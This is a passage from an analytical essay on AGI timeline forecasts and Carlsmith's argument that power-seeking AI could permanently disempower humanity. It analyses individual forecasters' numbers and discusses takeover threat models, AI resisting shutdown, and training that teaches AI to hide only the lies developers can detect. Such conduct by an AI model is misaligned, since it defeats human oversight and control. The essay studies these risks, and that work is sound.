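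LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, they estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as the human labor. (A footnote gives a different version, with "the top human performance" as the standard and no mention of cost, which is another reason not to read the results too finely.)

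The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' own products, so possibly nobody on the panel holds these exact views. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

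Superforecasters appear to have raised their estimates considerably since the tournament, when they gave advanced AI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, but the figures aren't directly comparable. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which the tournament's definition required unless AI transformed the world as much in some other way. The panels also have different members.

LEAP's experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A T of 80% is therefore only the panel's median, and some members presumably give far lower probabilities.

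The same wave also included a question about AI's effects, based on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their impact on society. Experts on average gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with technologies such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039, though the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, many experts seem to think that AI could change society enormously before it can do every office job. In the 2022 tournament, the test based on effects had the lowest probability, but its threshold was a rate of economic growth, a much narrower measure than impact on society.

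Forecasts on the site Metaculus give dates that look much earlier. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the median dates were February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI". By late July, Metaculus' own question list showed August 2028 and October 2032. T reaches 50% at the median date, so Metaculus users gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by October 2032, while LEAP's figures imply only 20% by 2039. But Metaculus counts general AI as having arrived when one system passes a short list of tests. A system could pass them without being able to remember what it was doing and work coherently for weeks, which most office jobs require.

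The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts a different milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace the human programmers at an AI company. The December 2025 version of its model forecast the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In February 2026 the project judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and moved AGI to between 2029 and 2032, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, was forecasting the automated coder for 2028. An AI that could replace programmers might still be far from meeting LEAP's test, unless it quickly helped to build an AI that met it.

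On October 8, 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so there is no clear way to mark the prediction right or wrong. The prediction can't supply a T for the formula either. Benaich does grade his predictions every year, and by his own count, two of the previous ten came true, five came partly true and three failed.

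### The case for later dates

Tournament teams who expected AGI late pointed out that, for about 75 years, optimistic predictions about AI had failed to allow for the obstacles. Some argued that deep learning, the method behind current AI, has limits that more computing power and data can't overcome, so AGI would need a further breakthrough.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues more specifically that AI learns far more slowly than people do. Its example is AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II about as well as top players. It needed vastly more practice than a person would, and it couldn't learn the game from scratch by trial and error. If AI needs that much practice, it may do poorly at jobs in which mistakes do serious damage and each case is new. But the example is old, and it is weak evidence about current models because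 a system that can apply what it learned elsewhere may need much less practice at a new task.

Physical limits also affect forecast dates. 一色 attributes the later dates in the December 2025 AI Futures model partly to shortages of electricity and chips and to delays in building data centers. The earlier version relied more heavily on AI speeding up its own improvement.

Strict definitions make late dates more plausible. Under LEAP's definition, AI that outperformed professionals in every office occupation but one would still not be AGI, so AGI could arrive late even if average progress were rapid. Cost could delay it further, since a system might be able to do a job years before it could do it cheaply enough. And for world GDP to grow by 15% in a year, companies would have to build and use new technology on a large scale as well as invent it.

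Recent forecasts, however, have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the same tendency among AI researchers, who in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, though it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

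LEAP may have the same problem. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organization METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts may have been about right for that model, but AI could improve in the seven months left in the year.

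This record is a good reason to distrust the latest dates for capable software. It is weaker evidence about the last few occupations or world growth, because most of the forecasts checked so far were about particular tasks over a year or two. Late dates therefore seem much easier to defend for the growth test than for APS systems.

### How far arrival can raise an estimate

The choice of T therefore limits how much the arrival of advanced AI can change someone's mind. As with Ada, Clara and Ben, arrival can multiply an overall estimate by at most 1/T, and by less if there is any leftover risk. On LEAP's rough figures, the limits are:

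| AGI by | Rough probability | Largest multiple (1/T) | An estimate of 1% by that date rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 5 | 5% |
| 2050 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 2065 | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 2100 | 80% | 1.25 | 1.25% |

If someone accepts the 80% for 2100 and still puts the risk by then at 1%, doubt about timelines explains little of that low estimate, because their conditional risk is at most 1.25%. Timelines could explain much more of the low estimates from the tournament's superforecasters. Their 13% for AGI by 2070 means their conditional risk could be up to 7.7 times their overall risk. Their 3.75% for the growth test means it could be up to 27 times as high, though Fay's case shows how misleading that second limit can be.

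The multiple of 1.25 applies to learning only that AGI will arrive before 2100. Learning that it will arrive early can raise the estimate of catastrophe by more. Suppose the same person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Catastrophes that follow such an early arrival can account for at most her whole 1%, so if AGI does arrive by 2039, her estimate for 2100 can rise to at most 1% divided by 20%, or 5%. It would reach 5% only if she had thought every catastrophe would follow an early arrival, perhaps because people would have had less time to prepare. If she thinks the arrival date doesn't affect the danger, her estimate will rise only to 1.25%.

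## Thirty-three forecasters who gave a number for each step

A survey's medians can't show how many respondents think like Ada and how many think like Ben. For that we need individual answers, and Joe Carlsmith has published some. Thirty-three people read his argument that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity, and nearly all of them gave a probability for each step. The first step is about timelines, so we can calculate the conditional risk each person's answers imply and see whether a low overall estimate comes from doubt about timelines or from low conditional risk.

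### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises about APS systems that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
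| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
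| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. The first premise is the timeline factor, T, and the other five multiply to a conditional risk, R, of about 8%. His timeline share is therefore only 14%. If APS systems were certain to become feasible by 2070, his estimate would rise from 5% to about 8%.

Carlsmith spent little time on the first premise. He pointed to work by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070. He also pointed to surveys of AI researchers, but thought their answers were too inconsistent to rely on heavily. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought an answer below 10% would be "weirdly confident".

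He didn't hold the overall figure firmly either. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low-end and high-end answers for every premise, and his central guess varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood. He also tried a version with only three premises, in case splitting an argument into many steps lowers the answer. He kept 65% for timelines and gave the other two premises 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This was a weak check because, as he pointed out, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

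In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gave no new figures for the premises, but earlier timelines are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Raising the first premise to 100% would have taken the product only to about 8%. Even adding the percentage point or two he had suggested for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit all six premises brings the total to about 10%. He had probably also come to think APS systems were more dangerous.

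### Who the forecasters were

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the argument, and twelve of them let Carlsmith publish their comments and numbers. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. The other eight are Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares and two anonymous reviewers, one a software engineer on an AI research team and the other an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, and the other ten are older.

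The remaining 21 were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract for their reviews, which also covered the AGI questions discussed earlier. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and identified them by number instead of name. Working alone, they gave the figures used here in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. They later questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, so these figures differ from the group medians of May 2023.

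### Low estimates from people who expected advanced AI

Twenty-two of the 33 forecasters (7 of the 12 reviewers and 15 of the 21 superforecasters) put the overall risk below 5%. Ten gave 5% or more, and one superforecaster answered "20% or around 0%", which could belong in either group.

Many of the 22 thought APS systems would probably become feasible by 2070. Their median probability for this was 57.5%, not far below Carlsmith's, and nine of them gave a higher figure than he did. The anonymous computer scientist gave over 99% for feasibility and less than 0.001% for catastrophe. Four superforecasters gave 90% or more for feasibility and between about 0% and 0.2% for catastrophe, counting the lower answer from the one who gave two.

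The table below omits most of those people because timelines obviously aren't why their estimates are low. It lists the cases where timelines could plausibly matter, plus Thorstad for contrast.

| Forecaster | T | P | Implied conditional risk | Timeline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% | 59% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 2 | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 43% |
| Superforecaster, expert 6 | 9% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 31% |
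| Superforecaster, non-expert 7 | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 8 | 15% | "Well below .5%" | Under 3.3% | Under 36% |
| Superforecaster, expert 2 | 10% | 0.0% | Under 0.5% | Under 31% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | 26% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 22% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 18% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 2% |

(The row for expert 2 treats 0.0% as anything below 0.05%.)

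Wallace is the only one who looks much like Ada. He thought APS systems were very unlikely by 2070, but gave them about a one in five chance of causing an existential catastrophe by then if they did become feasible. That is two and a half times Carlsmith's conditional risk, even though Wallace's overall estimate was less than half of Carlsmith's. Ranking them by overall estimate would wrongly suggest that Wallace was less worried about APS systems than Carlsmith was.

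Carlsmith's summary of the forecasters' main objections begins with "Longer timelines" for Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, as it does for Wallace, but other objections may have lowered Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's estimates more. Aschenbrenner also thought that people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, and Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Their conditional risks are 2% and 1.3%, so if they had given APS systems a 100% chance by 2070 and changed nothing else, both estimates would still have been well below Carlsmith's original 5%.

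### Counting the estimates that depend on timelines

By timeline share, only Wallace's low estimate depends mainly on timelines. Non-expert 2 has the next highest share, at 43%. That forecaster gave a 5% chance of arrival and an even lower conditional risk of 2%.

If we set T to one, two of the 22 estimates rise above 5%. Wallace's goes from 2% to 20%, but Tarsney's only from 3.5% to 6.4%. Tarsney already thought APS systems more likely than not, so making them certain less than doubles his estimate, which passes 5% because it started just below it.

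None of the 15 low estimates from superforecasters meets either test. The tournament's medians set only a loose upper limit on conditional risk, but the individual answers here show that these 15 people also gave low estimates of conditional risk.

Comparing people with Carlsmith gives a larger count. Non-expert 2's timeline factor is 13 times lower than his, and their conditional risk is a little under four times lower, so timelines account for 66% of the gap between their overall estimates on a log scale. For non-expert 7, timelines account for 51% of the gap. For Wallace, they account for about 200%, because his doubts about timelines alone would have put him 6.5 times below Carlsmith, but his higher conditional risk leaves him only 2.5 times below.

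Non-expert 8 is hard to classify because their overall estimate is unclear. Good Judgment's original data listed it as 0.01%, but Carlsmith changed it to "Well below .5%" after reading the review. Timelines explain most of the gap with Carlsmith if the forecaster meant a number above about 0.27%, but only a quarter of it if they meant 0.01%.

| Test | How many of the 22 | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline share is above half | 1 | Wallace |
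| Certain arrival raises the estimate above 5% | 2 | Wallace and Tarsney |
| Timelines explain most of the gap with Carlsmith | 3 or 4 | Wallace, non-expert 2, non-expert 7 and perhaps non-expert 8 |

The last count is higher because Carlsmith's conditional risk was only about 8%. Non-expert 2's conditional risk of 2% is far below certainty, and the timeline share counts all of that distance. But 2% isn't very far below 8%, so timelines explain most of the gap between non-expert 2 and Carlsmith. Lifland gave the same 65% for timelines as Carlsmith but a higher overall estimate of 30%. Measured against Lifland, timelines explain 45% of non-expert 2's gap and 29% of non-expert 7's, and Wallace is again the only one for whom they explain more than half.

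To find out why Carlsmith estimated 5% and non-expert 2 estimated 0.1%, the two should first compare their views on when APS systems will become feasible. But setting T to one seems like the right test for someone who now expects advanced AI, and it raises non-expert 2's estimate only to 2%.

Early timelines don't explain the high estimates, either. Soares put the overall risk above 77% and Kokotajlo at 65%. Their timeline factors, 85% and 77%, explain less than a tenth of the gap between each of them and Carlsmith. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who isn't among the 33, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had got 3% from the same premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and would now say something more like 4%. He attributed the difference mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, which again concerns the conditional risk.

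### Whether the counts survive other choices

The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, and two superforecasters' estimates are exactly 5%. If "low" means 5% or less, there are 24 low estimates, and four of them rise above 5% when T is one. With a cutoff of 10%, 26 estimates are low and two rise above it, Wallace's and Nanda's. With a cutoff of 1%, 19 are low and at least four rise above it (Aschenbrenner's, Garfinkel's, and those of non-experts 2 and 7), but only to between 1.3% and 2.5%. With each of these cutoffs, far fewer than half of the low estimates rise above it.

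The results also change little if we multiply each person's answers to the premises instead of using the overall estimate they stated. The two figures were far apart for a few people. Multiplying raises the number of low estimates to 26 but adds nobody to the first two counts.

A more serious worry is that the first premise may not be quite the right T, because it covers whether people could afford to build APS systems, not whether anyone does. If nobody has a reason to build them, they may never exist, and then the second premise belongs with the timeline factor. Moving it there raises non-expert 2's timeline share to 53%. Non-expert 8 might also pass either test, depending on what "well below" meant, but no other forecaster changes sides.

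The definition of advanced AI could matter more, since APS is a fairly loose standard. Good Judgment's group thought AGI half as likely as feasible APS systems, so suppose we halve everyone's timeline factor and keep the overall estimates the same. This probably exaggerates the implied conditional risks, because it treats APS systems that fall short of AGI as harmless. Even so, it adds only non-expert 2 to the first count and nobody clearly to the second, though non-expert 7 lands almost exactly on 5%.

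The format is also biased. It has one premise about timelines and five about danger, so anyone reluctant to give high probabilities will tend to end up with a low conditional risk. Someone who answered 60% to every premise would get an overall estimate of 4.7% and a timeline share of a sixth, despite being as doubtful about timelines as about each of the other steps. If we lower the threshold for the timeline share from a half to a sixth, eight or nine of the 22 meet it.

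This seems like a good reason not to rely too heavily on the timeline share here. It is a weaker objection to the count as a whole, because most of the conditional risks are too far below 5% for a modest bias to explain. Of the 22 low estimates, the median implied conditional risk is below 1%. The format would need to have lowered the typical low forecaster's answer more than fivefold to hide a conditional risk of 5%. That is possible with five premises, but most of these forecasters would need to have erred in the same direction.

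### How far thirty-three people can take us

The sample is small enough that one more person like Wallace would double the first count, so "one of 22" doesn't imply that about 5% of all people with low estimates are like him. The sample was also far from random. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, solicited the reviews and paid for the superforecasters' work. Carlsmith warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned", and several of his reviewers had worked on it. Good Judgment selected its forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. We can't infer much from either group about, for example, a typical machine learning researcher who has never thought about the topic and says 1%.

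Some answers are also too vague or too small to support exact calculations. Non-expert 3 gave "Less than 1%", and the anonymous computer scientist gave only bounds. Expert 10 gave two sets of forecasts under two definitions of strategic awareness, which Carlsmith averaged. Expert 8 gave an overall estimate of 0.000002%, or one in fifty million. These answers would make an average unreliable, but they don't affect the first two counts, because each person's result on both tests is the same under any reasonable reading.

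The forecasts are also old. Most predate ChatGPT, and many forecasters have since raised their expectations for AI. Among superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the most common forecast went from AI being the technology of the decade in the first wave to the technology of the century in the eighth, in spring 2026. They are a different group from the people who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, but fewer forecasters would presumably now put the chance of feasible APS systems by 2070 at 5% or 9%.

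The age of the forecasts matters less for timelines, because setting T to one already makes the largest revision that new evidence about timelines could justify. With that change, 20 of the 22 estimates stay below 5%. The median across all 33 people rises from about 0.5% to between 1.3% and 2%, a range that reflects the vague answers. However, the forecasters might not give such low conditional risks today.

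Between September 2022 and May 2023, the median timeline factor in Good Judgment's group rose from 67.5% to 80%, and the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. If these were one person's numbers, timelines would explain only about 14% of the increase on a log scale. But new forecasters had joined, so the rise could partly reflect who was answering, and the median overall estimate needn't equal the product of the medians for each step. Still, the change hints that doubt about timelines wasn't the main thing keeping the group's estimates low.

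Forecasters with low timeline factors also tended to have low conditional risks. Ten of the 33 gave feasible APS systems less than a 50% chance by 2070. All ten put the overall risk below 5%, and all but Wallace had an implied conditional risk under 4%. Among the other 23, about half had a conditional risk above 5%. Perhaps some people give low numbers for both factors because they doubt that AI will become very capable. If so, evidence of rapid progress might raise both, and raising T while holding R fixed would understate how much their estimates should rise.

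The 2070 deadline could produce the same pattern, because APS systems that arrive just before it have little time to cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives them only a 5% chance of arriving by 2070 probably expects that, if they do, it will be close to that date. So part of non-expert 2's low conditional risk may be doubt about timelines that the split counts as confidence about safety. Carlsmith noted that his numbers would be higher for a later date, or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems had been developed. None of the 33 gave premise-by-premise answers for a second date, so we can't tell how much higher theirs would have been.

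## What keeps the conditional estimates low

Even if APS systems were certain to become feasible by 2070, 20 of the 22 low estimates would stay below 5%, so most of these forecasters must have expected something else to prevent a catastrophe. To show what that was, the table compares superforecasters' median answers with Carlsmith's on each premise. The medians are from Good Judgment's final round in May 2023. The last column counts each halving relative to Carlsmith's figure as −1, and a positive number means that the superforecasters' figure was higher.

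| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Difference in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | +0.3 |
| 2. They have strong incentives to | 80% | 90% | +0.2 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | +0.5 |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | −1.4 |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | −3.0 |
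| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | −1.2 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | −4.6 |

The superforecasters' answers multiply to a 42% chance that Carlsmith's first three premises are all true, twice his own 21%. The two forecasts are fairly close once the fourth premise is included, with the superforecasters giving a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage and Carlsmith 14%.

The superforecasters diverge from Carlsmith on the fifth premise, giving only a 5% chance that this power-seeking would grow into permanent disempowerment, an eighth of his figure. That answer lowers the product of their estimates more than their answers on the fourth and sixth premises do together.

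Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for each premise puts them 25 times below Carlsmith, but the product of a group's medians needn't match its median overall estimate. Their median overall estimate was 1%, only five times below his. The table is therefore a better guide to which premises they doubted than to the size of the gap.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith gave this as a reason for his reluctance to defer to the superforecasters on it. Two people could expect the same events and still disagree about how bad a future run by AI systems would be.

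Someone might think that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to share the right values, or that the AI systems would be conscious and have good lives. Carlsmith doubted the first idea, arguing that if people program a machine to lose at chess, making it smarter won't lead it to see that it ought to win. Tarsney, one of his reviewers, thought it plausible that people in such a scenario should have given the AI systems power anyway.

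Of the 21 superforecasters who answered alone in September 2022, nine gave this premise 95% or more and eight gave it 20% or less. When a group is this split, a few people changing their minds or joining can move the median a long way, which may be why this group's median fell from 76.5% to 40% by May 2023.

Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%. A reader who disagrees with their ethics would still need a reason to reject their 5% estimate for disempowerment.

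### The difficulty of killing everyone

Teams in the 2022 tournament had to write down the main arguments behind their members' forecasts, and Hadshar collected them. Many arguments for low figures were about logistics. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another team thought an AI would not hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, just as it would not exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither would threaten it.

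Other teams replied that an AI might kill remote populations without looking for them, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet because computers work better in the cold. Participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any threat in the tournament. Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* that this may be because AI, unlike a virus or a nuclear war, could deliberately track down survivors.

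The logistics of killing everyone can't explain most of the disagreement about extinction between the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for a global catastrophe, and the experts' was 25% of theirs, so the two groups roughly agreed about how hard it would be to get from a catastrophe to extinction. On a log scale, the gap between their catastrophe estimates is about 84% as large as the gap between their extinction estimates.

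Logistics matter even less for Carlsmith's fifth premise, because an AI could leave the Sahara alone and still permanently control everything that matters to humanity's future. To put disempowerment at 5%, a forecaster needs a reason to think AI systems would fail to take control or wouldn't try.

### Defense, correction and motive

One tournament team thought that an AI would need time to gain control of mines, chip supply chains and robot factories, and that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries would try to stop it. AI could also help the defenders, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. Several teams expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons or to keep a human in the loop.

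According to the opposing rationales, armed forces have a reason to hand decisions to AI because they want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and it might take only one careless developer to create a dangerous system. Carlsmith added that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services, in which case an army would have no obvious target. But he thought large-scale power-seeking would face serious obstacles, since factories and laboratories are hard to hide and people would have AI systems of their own.

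Some of Carlsmith's reviewers expected people to notice dangerous behavior early and correct it. Garfinkel had argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, systems should fail in alarming ways well before they can fail catastrophically, and developers presumably won't keep building systems that fail like that. Carlsmith thought this could well happen. A frightening AI failure might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

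However, a correction can hide a problem without solving it. Developers who penalize an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems should be better at predicting what people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer even if the systems are no safer.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, doubted that there would be many such warnings, because he thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expected people to fail to act on any warning they got, and predicted that even COVID-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning, would not persuade governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less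 damage. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people, the response could include research bans and threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he didn't expect an AI to kill that many people without killing everyone.

This disagreement matters most for the fifth premise. If Soares is right, disempowerment becomes very likely once the fourth premise is true, and Carlsmith was considering a higher figure for that reason. The superforecasters' 5% implies a 95% chance that people avoid permanent disempowerment by 2070 even if AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. That seems very confident about a situation nobody has experienced, although people have recovered from many disasters on that scale.

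Some tournament teams thought an AI would have no motive to harm people. It might find them useful, or look for resources in space, where there are far more. Others answered that an AI needs no ill will, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results used to support this kind of claim, including a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Even if all five challenges succeed, AI systems might still seek power, but the case for expecting this would have to depend on less formal arguments.

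It is hard to tell how much any of these arguments affected the tournament's forecasts. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the Good Judgment reviews, wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup. A comment on Hadshar's post quotes another participant, who remembered a forecaster estimating that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future. The higher estimates may have problems too. The organizers gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and one commenter suspected that the list had influenced the experts.

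### Whether many steps lower the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, argues that breaking a prediction into many steps tends to make the final probability too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his explanation. People estimate the probability of a late step without fully imagining that all the earlier steps have happened, and they may forget other routes to the same outcome. Because they also avoid extreme probabilities, someone who wants a low final probability can get one by adding more steps. Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver's list of six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, all of which Trump survived.

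Soares applied this to Carlsmith's argument. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will answer about 50% at each step, so an argument with n steps gives an estimate of about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for his shorter version with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that the format had produced it. Soares's own estimate also fell with more steps, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six.

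Soares also thought that forecasters who treat each step as a fresh uncertainty miss a connection between the steps. If the first few surprising premises turn out to be true, whoever predicted them probably understood something important, which makes the remaining premises more likely.

Lifland objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. He thought the real difficulty is reaching a position in which no developer anywhere will ever deploy a system that does. If that is very hard, some of the premises deserve probabilities close to 100%, which people are reluctant to give. Carlsmith agreed that such a position is important. Lifland also suggested estimating the chance of a very good future, but Carlsmith thought that would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

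Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors would one day revive people preserved by cryonics, which keeps them at very low temperatures after death. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He admitted that it is very hard to fully imagine that those steps have happened. But he thought the method was good because businesses use it to predict how many people will get through each step of a sale, and it works much better for them than guessing the total.

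Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen, and that you should then multiply the probabilities. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. His own argument needs at least two steps, because AI has to arrive and people then have to lose control of it. He also saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when it arrives.

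Splitting up the argument can also push an estimate upward. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers are competent. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes a similar error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of about 10%, but estimating each at 5% raises the total to about 40%.

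The objection that people avoid extreme answers seems stronger against Carlsmith's estimate than against the superforecasters'. Most of his answers are between 40% and 80%, as Soares would predict. The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, well below the 1.6% that six answers of 50% would give, largely because they gave disempowerment only 5%. If they were reluctant to go near zero, their true estimate for that premise may have been even lower.

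In September 2022, nine of the 21 superforecasters put the fifth premise, disempowerment, at 5% or less. A single answer that low keeps the total at or below 5%, however few premises the argument has. These forecasters may still have made the first mistake Yudkowsky describes. They had to imagine that AI systems had already escaped human control and done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who answered with the world of 2022 in mind would probably have given too low a number.

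### Totals that contradict their premises

Good Judgment also asked each superforecaster for an overall estimate, so we can look for the bias by comparing it with the product of the same person's premises. For 13 of the 21, the two match or nearly match. That sounds reassuring, but these forecasters may simply have multiplied their answers, in which case any bias in the premises would be in the total too. Another four gave vague or missing answers, or answers that Carlsmith had averaged. In the remaining four cases the two figures clearly differ:

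| Superforecaster | Product of premises | Stated total | Conditional risk from premises | Conditional risk from stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 0.01% | 7.4% |
| Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 19% | 14% |

Three of the four people gave a total above their product, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but four people are too few to show a pattern. Expert 4's total is 700 times the product and Expert 9's is about 37 times, while non-expert 1's differs from the product by less than a factor of two.

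Differences that large suggest confusion more than a modest bias. The chance that all six premises are true can't be higher than the conditional probability of any one of them. Expert 9 gave the last premise 10% and the total 15%, which is impossible. Expert 4 gave both disempowerment and the total 5%, which is consistent only if the other five premises are certain, but Expert 4 gave the last one 6%.

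Expert 4 may have ignored the instruction to assume that the earlier premises were true. This forecaster's last three answers, 7%, 5% and 6%, make little sense as conditional probabilities alongside a total of 5%, but they seem plausible as overall probabilities of a trillion-dollar failure, disempowerment and catastrophe. If Expert 4 meant them that way, the total is roughly right and multiplying the answers is a mistake. The same explanation might apply to Expert 9, whose total of 15% equals their answer for disempowerment.

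Either forecaster may also have included catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, although the question asked only about those that do. Carlsmith's own 5% might have influenced Expert 4. The spreadsheet could contain errors like the ones Carlsmith corrected for non-expert 8, and nobody can check Expert 4's answers against the written review because that forecaster declined to publish it. The exercise didn't demand much precision either. Good Judgment's survey closely followed *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, which asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely people found claims that it described as imprecise.

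The implied conditional risks are therefore less certain than they look. Expert 4's premises imply that APS systems would be almost harmless, but the total Expert 4 stated implies nearly as much worry about them as Carlsmith had in 2021. The total seems more trustworthy here, because Expert 4 had to understand only one question to give it. But for the 13 people whose two figures match, the stated total offers no independent check on the premises.

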